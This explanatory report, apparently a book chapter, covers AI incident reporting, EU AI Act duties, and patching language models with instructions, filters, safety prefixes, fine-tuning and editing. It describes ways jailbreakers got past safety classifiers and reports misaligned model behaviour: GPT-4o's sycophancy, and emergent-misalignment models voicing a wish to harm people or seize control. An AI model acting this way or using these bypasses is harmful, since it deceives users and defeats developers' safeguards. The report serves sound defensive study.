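The first bug began on August 5, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the problem worse, and at its peak, during one hour on August 31, it affected 16 percent. About 30 percent of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up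 messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug affected a much larger share of some users' requests than of requests overall. The bug was far rarer on other companies' clouds, where it affected at most 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on servers with Google's TPU chips on August 25. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

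The third bug's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Different steps in the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

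This bug was unusually hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It later reversed the change in Opus 3 after users' complaints fitted the pattern. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well, which was sensible because failing to reproduce such an erratic fault is weak evidence that it is absent.

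Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases all missed the problems. The company partly blames noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests might barely change a benchmark score. As a rough example, suppose a model answers 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, and a fault halves its accuracy on 0.8 percent of requests. The expected score falls by 0.32 percentage points, while chance variation in the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the benchmark questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

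Privacy controls also slowed the investigation, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The complaints were confusing because symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. A dated log of every change, shown next to the complaint count, might have helped engineers see the link sooner. OpenAI had also relied on users to reveal a problem its tests had missed, an overly flattering GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025.

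The account is unusually detailed, but it comes from Anthropic itself. It gives the share of affected requests only for the routing bug, so outsiders can't judge the full extent of the other two. Anthropic also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but readers can't check this from the account.

### Reports from outside

Some flaws go unnoticed until a researcher or customer looks for them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the owner confirms and repairs it, and both publish the details on an agreed date. The finder usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, so that the owner can't suppress the report. A bug bounty adds a payment, which normally depends on the flaw's severity and covers only the kinds of flaw the owner listed in advance.

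Both arrangements suit software flaws that an owner can reproduce reliably and then remove. With a language model, the finder may have seen a harmful reply once in 20 attempts, and the owner may never see it. A bounty should therefore specify how often an attack must work and on which snapshot of the model. It should also define when two prompts exploit the same flaw, because otherwise one finder could claim 50 payments by rewording the same attack.

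Disclosure deadlines also cause problems when the owner can't fully remove a weakness, as with prompt injection. Publishing the method after 90 days gives attackers something that still works, but publishing nothing leaves customers unaware that they are exposed. The best compromise is probably to publish the class of weakness and the available protections early but withhold the exact prompts.

The finder must also decide whom to tell. The syrup fault might come from the chain's search, the provider's fine-tuning or the original model. If it comes from the original model, other companies' assistants could have it too, and a report to the pharmacy wouldn't reach those companies. Rao and colleagues quote Longpre and co-authors, who say there is no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for acting together on serious flaws. A standard flaw report would make cooperation easier.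 It could record the snapshot, settings, prompts, number of attempts and failures, the requirement that the replies broke, and any other systems where the finder saw the same behaviour.

Conventional software has a shared system for numbering security flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry identifies a flaw and the affected product versions, so administrators can check whether their company runs one. Some faults in AI systems fit this system well. In 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data through a specially written email.

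The wrong syrup dose is harder to record. Customers of a hosted service may have no version number to compare with the entry, and the fault may depend on the chain's leaflets as well as on the model. It is also unclear when to mark the entry as fixed, because a repair that lowers the failure rate from 20 percent to 1 percent makes customers much safer but does not remove the fault. An entry for such a fault would need to include a measured failure rate and the test used to measure it, as well as the affected versions.

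Little of this was common practice by March 2026. Rao and colleagues found that experts were still asking where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and workshop participants thought incident collection depended too much on news coverage. A faulty dose that an engineer catches in time is unlikely to appear in any of them.

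### Monitoring and reporting duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some of this work for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act defines a provider as whoever puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, so the pharmacy chain would be the assistant's provider. An ordinary customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, but giving advice on doses might bring it under the rules for medical devices.

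Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Providers must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template. It also confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the Act, so the monitoring duty doesn't permit the chain to keep every conversation.

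Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are failures that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of infrastructure. It can file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

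artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the amendment kept this as the Act's general application date. The amendment doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without those rules the two articles have no systems to apply to. The most natural reading is therefore that the duties take practical effect on the later dates.

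| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 formally begin to apply. |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III. |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules begin for the products covered by Annex I. |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

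Providers of Annex III systems may get the monitoring guidance only three months before they need it. Guidance on incidents is also late. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template in September 2025, but it has not yet published the final version, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It has published a separate template for serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models.

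The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, incident reports will generally go to the EU's AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority. The chain rents its model from an unrelated company, so it would report to the national authority.

Systems on the market before the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are for public authorities. A large repair could therefore bring an old system under the Act, which gives its owner a reason to leave the design unchanged. The duty to report incidents also has a high threshold. Thirty wrong doses that harm nobody would not count as a serious incident, although a regulator would want that warning.

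If a child were seriously harmed, a provider subject to Article 73 would have to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The engineers should therefore save the faulty version, with its instructions, leaflets and logs, before they repair it.

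## Patches that leave the weights unchanged

Once the pharmacy chain's engineers have saved the faulty version, they can start repairing the syrup fault. The provider might need weeks to fine-tune the model and test it again, but parents are asking about doses today. In the meantime, the chain can patch the system around the model. It can change the instructions, filter requests and replies, or ask the provider to put a small trained prefix in front of every request. An instruction takes the least work to make and a prefix usually takes the most, though a filter can cost more to run.

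| Patch | How it is made | Where it acts | Time to ship, before testing | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Someone edits the standing text. | In the text the model reads before each request | Minutes | Restore the old text. |
| Filter | Engineers write a rule or train a classifier. | On the request, the reply or both | Hours for a rule, often days for a classifier | Switch it off or reload the old version. |
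| Learned prefix | A training program adjusts a short block of numbers. | Between the text and the model's first layer | Hours of training, then a small download | Stop adding it. |

### Changed instructions

An engineer could add a sentence telling the assistant to ask which strength is on the bottle before it gives a volume. The change takes effect with the next request and needs no training.

OpenAI used this kind of patch when GPT-4o became too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the model's instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

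Instructions may also have contributed to the flattery. Willison (2025) compared the model's instructions from before and after the fix and found that the old ones included a line about adapting to the user's tone and preference. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed the launch instructions. In its longer account, OpenAI mainly blames changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Since a single sentence might have this effect, the pharmacy should test its own new sentence before relying on it.

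An instruction can suppress a habit without removing it. GPT-5.5, for example, kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which metaphors about creatures were rewarded. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to replies that didn't use the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

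OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex, its programming assistant, not to talk about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also forbids gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI published a command for users who want the creatures back, which starts Codex without the instruction. The command is useful only because the habit of mentioning them is still in the model's weights.

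A model can also fail to follow an instruction. As David C pointed out, language models have no separate channel for commands, so a customer's words can compete with the chain's instructions. If the assistant asks about the strength in 95 percent of test conversations, the chain will have fewer wrong doses but still can't claim that every dose is right.

### Retraining a filter from a few attacks

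A filter is a separate program, so it can block a reply whatever caused the model to write it. For the syrup, the filter might need only a fixed rule that blocks any reply giving a volume that doesn't match the leaflet for the strength the customer named.

Jailbreaks are harder to filter. These are ways of wording a request that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Attackers can keep changing the wording, so a list of forbidden phrases soon goes out of date. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed updating the filter whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack:

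1. Engineers collect one or more successful examples of the attack.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Engineers fine-tune an input filter, itself a small language model, on these variants and on harmless requests.
4. They adjust its threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

The team tested this on six attack strategies and three models, including GPT-4o, with up to 1,000 generated variants per strategy. After the filter had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6 percent on average. For altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, the rate fell by 93.6 percent. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 if altered.

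The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12 percent, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well against familiar attacks, but their performance dropped more when the attacks changed.

These early results were promising, but the altered attacks were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can study a new filter and adapt. The harmless requests used to train the filter came from the same collection as those used to count mistaken refusals, so the small increase in refusals may not hold for other users. Rapid response requires someone to notice a successful attack first. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may be inadequate when a single harmful reply can cause serious damage.

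Later work at Anthropic, co-authored by Peng, found that attackers could get around filters by exploiting what each filter had access to. More examples of old attacks might not have helped, so the researchers changed the filter design.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from written rules instead of observed attacks. Their "constitution" lists permitted subjects, such as common medicines, and forbidden ones, such as making restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both, and software translates them, rephrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques. The team trained an input filter and an output filter on these examples. The output filter checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

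To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, with rewards of up to $15,000 each. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The methods in the best-scoring reports often exploited the automatic grading by getting very long answers or rewording the questions to sound harmless, so they may have extracted less useful information than their scores suggest.

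The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version refused an additional 0.38 percent of conversations, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and used 23.7 percent more compute. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. But human testers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results can't support a claim about the later version. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

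*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless text, or make the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request. The team replaced the separate filters with one that checks the request and reply together. The existing input filter did this well without special training.

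Using a larger model to read both the prompt and the response took 50 percent more compute than the old pair of filters. The team reduced this by checking every conversation with a filter that needs little compute and passing only the suspicious ones to a better filter. In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, which takes numbers the protected model already computes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to get a score. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combined both scores.

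The table gives the results for the four designs, with costs relative to the older filters. A serious weakness means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 730 |
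| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 380 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 500 |

The final system clearly uses less computing power than the old one, adding about 1 percent to what Claude Opus 4 needs, by Anthropic's estimate. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and at the old rate they would have found 3.7 on average. If the final system were no more secure than the old one, they would still have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding so few. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

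No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some against the preceding two-stage design, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. Much of that drop came before the new design, because the older filters in the table already refused 0.073 percent. The two middle designs refused less than the final one.

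### When most requests are harmless

A filter with a low error rate can still block many harmless requests. Suppose customers send a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless requests and catches 95 of the harmful ones, it blocks 5,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests are harmful.

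The general formula for the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

b · t / (b · t + (1 − b) · f)

where b is the share of all requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it blocks. When harmful requests are rare, reducing f helps much more than increasing t. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, the share would barely change. Reducing f to 0.05 percent would lower the number of wrongly blocked requests to 500 and raise the share to about 16 percent.

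The pharmacy would therefore be wrong to treat every blocked customer as an attacker. It could send blocked requests to a pharmacist, if it has enough pharmacists to handle 5,000 extra questions per million. A second, more accurate filter could reduce that number, which is the main advantage of Anthropic's two-stage design.

Wrong refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Customers asking about medicines might also be wrongly refused more often, so the chain should measure the rate of wrong refusals on its own harmless questions.

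### Learned safety prefixes

A learned prefix works like an instruction written in numbers instead of words. A language model first turns each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The prefix is a series of extra embeddings that software places before those of the customer's text. They don't have to correspond to any words, so a training program can adjust their numbers freely.

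*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) calls its 50-token prefix a safety policy patch. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the prefix has about 200,000 trainable parameters, or 0.003 percent of the model's size.

Training needs a safer reference model, which can be a different kind of model that the team can use only through an online service. In the first stage, the prefix learns to make the original model imitate the reference model's replies. In the second, the training program compares a safe reply from the reference model with a worse one from the original. It minimises

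loss = −ln σ(β(A − B))

A is the logarithm of the factor by which the prefix multiplies the probability of the safe reply, and B is the same for the worse reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the team usually set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. Training changes only the prefix. If the prefix leaves both replies as likely as before, the loss is 0.69. If it makes the safe reply ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

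Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone left the replies almost as toxic as before, while preference training alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing.

Arif and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. For toxicity, they sampled 25 replies to each difficult prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic reply.

| Model | Original | With a one-line safety instruction | With the prefix | Safer reference model |
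|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix did far better than the instruction "Generate safe responses," but these were base models without the safety changes, and an assistant trained to follow instructions might have responded better to it. The writing also became less fluent by the team's measure, especially for Llama-3. Another experiment in the same paper gives 43 percent instead of 12.5 percent for LLaMA-2 with a toxicity prefix, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

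For gender bias, the team used 144 prompts about people at work. A separate prefix reduced the share of LLaMA-2's sentences containing gendered words from 66 percent to 1 percent. A measure of the model's hidden preference for male or female words improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.49. For harmful requests, the team used 320 prompts and three models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The patched models gave unsafe answers about as rarely as their safer reference models, and withstood several adaptive attacks about as well.

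A prefix is easy to distribute. The LLaMA-2 patch takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model, and took 1.7 hours to train. It added 2.5 percent overhead to running the model, compared with 24 percent for a version of LoRA fine-tuning. The LoRA version reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73 percent compared with 69 percent for the patch.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger assistants that companies now sell. The pharmacy also couldn't add a prefix through an ordinary chat service that accepts only text, so the service's provider would have to train and install the prefix.

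### Combining patches

Owners tend to add patches one at a time as they find new faults, but a patch that works alone may interfere with another. Arif and colleagues tried several ways of combining their toxicity and bias prefixes for LLaMA-2. In the combined training runs below, half the examples in the second round came from the toxicity data, to help the model keep what it had learned.

| Prefix | Prompts with a toxic reply | Sentences with gendered words |
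|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Bias only | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
| Toxicity prefix, followed by a newly trained bias prefix | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix, trained on toxicity and then bias | 58% | 3% |

With the bias prefix, the model's text on the toxicity prompts became highly repetitive, and the team warns against counting the prefix's apparent success on both problems as a real improvement. Averaging the prefixes removed the protection against toxicity entirely, and concatenating them removed most of it. The team nevertheless concludes that simple concatenation combines the patches, which contradicts its own results. Training one prefix on both problems was the best compromise, though toxic replies were still more common than with the toxicity prefix alone.

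Adding a second filter can increase the number of harmless requests refused. If two filters each wrongly block 0.5 percent of harmless requests, and either can refuse a request, together they block between 5,000 and 10,000 per million, depending on how often they block the same ones. Two filters with different weaknesses catch more attacks but also tend to refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic's final system avoids some of these extra refusals by averaging the filters' scores for suspicious conversations.

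An instruction can also conflict with a filter. If the pharmacy tells its assistant to explain the doses for both syrup strengths, a filter that allows only doses for the customer's own strength will block correct answers. The engineers therefore need to test the patches together as well as separately, and to check the order in which they act.

### Where the patched claim holds

All of these patches leave the faulty behaviour in the weights, so the chain can claim that its app gives the right syrup volumes only where the patch is present and working. If its website uses the same model without the filter, parents there can still get the wrong dose. People who download a model's released weights may be able to remove the filter.

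Let c be the share of faulty replies that pass through a filter and m the share of those that it misses. The share that reaches customers is then

c · m + (1 − c)

If the filter misses one in 1,000 of the faulty replies it checks, but 2 percent of faulty replies bypass it, about 2.1 percent of faulty replies reach customers. Almost all of these bypassed the filter, so a better filter would hardly help.

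A filter can also detect harmful text correctly but be badly connected to the system that should stop it. During Sharma and colleagues' human tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to rely on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. The pharmacy should regularly test every route to the model, including any backup service, by sending a harmless request that the filter should block.

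Changing the model can also break a patch outside it. A learned prefix may not work with new weights, because training fitted its numbers to the old ones. Anthropic's probe also depends on the old weights, since it reads the protected model's internal numbers. A separate filter that reads only text is easier to keep, though the new model might make mistakes that the filter doesn't recognise.

If the provider later says it has corrected the syrup fault in the weights, the engineers should repeat their tests in a private copy with the filter switched off. Otherwise the filter could hide a failed repair, much as Anthropic's workaround for dropped tokens hid another bug.

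## Patches that change the weights

The filter stops wrong syrup volumes from reaching parents, but the model still writes them. To stop this, the pharmacy chain's provider has to change the weights. It can fine-tune the model on corrected examples, edit a single stored association, or calculate a change that comes with a proof. Fine-tuning usually makes the right answers more likely, but it guarantees nothing about the repaired cases or any others. An edit sets exactly what one layer returns for one pattern of activity, and is designed to change the layer's output for other patterns as little as possible. A provable repair guarantees the right result for every input the engineers list, but not for other inputs.

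### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The provider could collect 500 conversations about the syrup, correct the volumes in them and train the model on the result with the ordinary update rule. Engineers would then ask the model new questions about the syrup and count the errors. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to know where in the network the fault lies.

The main hazard is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the same weights serve many tasks. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the syrup examples, that is, the list of slopes ∂L/∂w for all the weights. Let g_old be the gradient for another task, such as quoting adult doses. A training step changes the weights by −η · g_new, so it changes the loss on adult doses by about

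−η · (g_old · g_new)

If the product in brackets is negative, learning about the syrup makes the model's answers about adult doses worse. During the original training, later batches would have included adult doses and moved the weights back. The 500 syrup conversations include no adult doses, so nothing in the patch's training corrects the damage.

In a well-trained model, g_old averages close to zero, so the first small steps do little harm. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, because the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Short training runs and small steps therefore limit the damage. Mixing old examples with the new ones also helps, but a provider that built on another company's model may not have that company's training data.

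### Mixing old and new weights

The provider can also fine-tune the model fully and then go only part of the way:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

Here θ stands for all the weights, and α runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). Suppose the loss on other tasks is lowest at θ_old, the loss on the syrup is lowest at θ_new, and each rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. The mixed model then has α² of the damage that full fine-tuning does to other tasks, and it still lacks (1 − α)² of the repair on the syrup.

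| α | Share of the repair achieved | Share of the damage suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Real networks behave less neatly, but patching can greatly improve accuracy on some tasks with little loss on others. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco et al., 2022) applied this method to CLIP, an image model, for nine tasks it did badly. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

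The losses in the table can improve, however, while the answers customers see remain wrong. If the probability of the right syrup volume rises from 5 to 40 percent while a wrong one stays at 60, the loss falls sharply but the assistant still usually gives the wrong dose. The engineers should choose α with one set of questions and measure the result with another. The mixture is also a new model, so it needs its own tests.

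### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour on subjects far from those in the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and co-authors (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. When asked about things unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because those 48 questions weren't chosen for their results.

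*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

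Training on correct syrup volumes should therefore be safe in this respect. But if some of the 500 examples contain plausible wrong doses, the repair itself could cause trouble, so the provider should check every example against the leaflet before training.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This suggests that narrow training strengthens a character the model had already learned from its training text. The explanation isn't settled, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the question as open in November.

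Fine-tuning a model on narrow, flawed data can make it broadly misaligned, but estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad advice seems to produce the effect more easily. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of three such datasets.

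Some remedies need only a little extra data or less training, but the evidence that they remove the problem is mixed. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the effect of insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training replies. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided the effect in five of seven affected runs by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. The effect counted as avoided if a test found no significant difference from a model trained on secure code. With adversarial prompts, however, one early-stopped model did about as badly as its fully trained version.

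*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that three mitigations used in production lowered the rate of misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour that remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them harmless. After a repair to the model's answers about doses, the pharmacy should therefore also test unrelated subjects and ask its questions in several settings.

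### Editing one association with ROME

Model editing is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The team first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and added noise to the words naming the subject. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points.

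Each layer of the model contains a small two-part network. The first part produces a list of numbers called the key. The second multiplies the key by a matrix W to produce another list, called the value, which later layers use. ROME treats W as a store of associations, in which the key represents a subject and the value represents the information stored about that subject. Changing one association requires a key k* and a new value v*. Meng and colleagues compute k* by averaging the key over short texts that end with the subject's name. They then search for a v* that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how it describes the subject.

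The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between what the layer should return and what it returns now. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which keys are common, and its inverse directs the change away from them. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose W returns every key unchanged. The key (1, 0) is stored once and the key (0, 1) three times, so C has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The engineers want the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1).

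1. The layer now returns (1, 1), so the gap is (2, 0).
2. C⁻¹k* is (1, 1/3), and multiplying it by k* gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.
3. Λ is therefore (2, 0) divided by 4/3, or (1.5, 0).
4. Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 1/3) gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 0).
5. Adding this to W gives a matrix with rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into exactly (3, 1). It also turns (1, 0) into (2.5, 0), an error of 1.5, and (0, 1) into (0.5, 1), an error of 0.5. The common key has the smaller error, and no other change that meets the requirement has a smaller total squared error over the four stored keys.

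If the engineers then notice the second error and use the same formula to make (0, 1) return (0, 1) again, the top row becomes (2.5, 0). This partly undoes the first edit, because the key (1, 1) now returns (2.5, 1) instead of (3, 1).

ROME guarantees only one layer's output for one averaged key. A customer's wording produces a slightly different key, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Even if the edited layer outputs the right value, later layers may still produce a wrong sentence.

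### Editing under realistic conditions

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 percent, but in the paper's realistic test, the average on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5 percent.

The older tests helped the models by supplying the correct earlier words of the answer as they generated each next word, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. The tests also cut the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hid any errors after that point. One edited model correctly began its answer about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison, ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8b fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent when replies ran until the model ended them.

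Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last column is the test's score for how well the edits left unrelated knowledge intact.

| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated knowledge after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
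| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT, which extends ROME to batches | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND, in which a second network predicts the change | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE, which adds a memory module | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE, which adds a memory module | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

None of these is usable for regular maintenance. GRACE preserves all other answers but hardly ever makes the correction, while fine-tuning makes about half the corrections and ruins most other answers. The models tested are old and small, and Yang and colleagues left out methods that put the new fact in the prompt. A pharmacy that wants its assistant to know a new dose would do better to update the leaflet the assistant retrieves.

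Editing also suits facts better than behaviours. The right syrup volume depends on which bottle the parent has, and that rule is not stored in a single association. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on an even less suitable task, removing backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of tests, the attacks still worked 92 to 97 percent of the time.

An advantage for auditors is that some edits can be traced. ROME's change to the weights has rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this to identify the edited layer.

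### Repair with a proof

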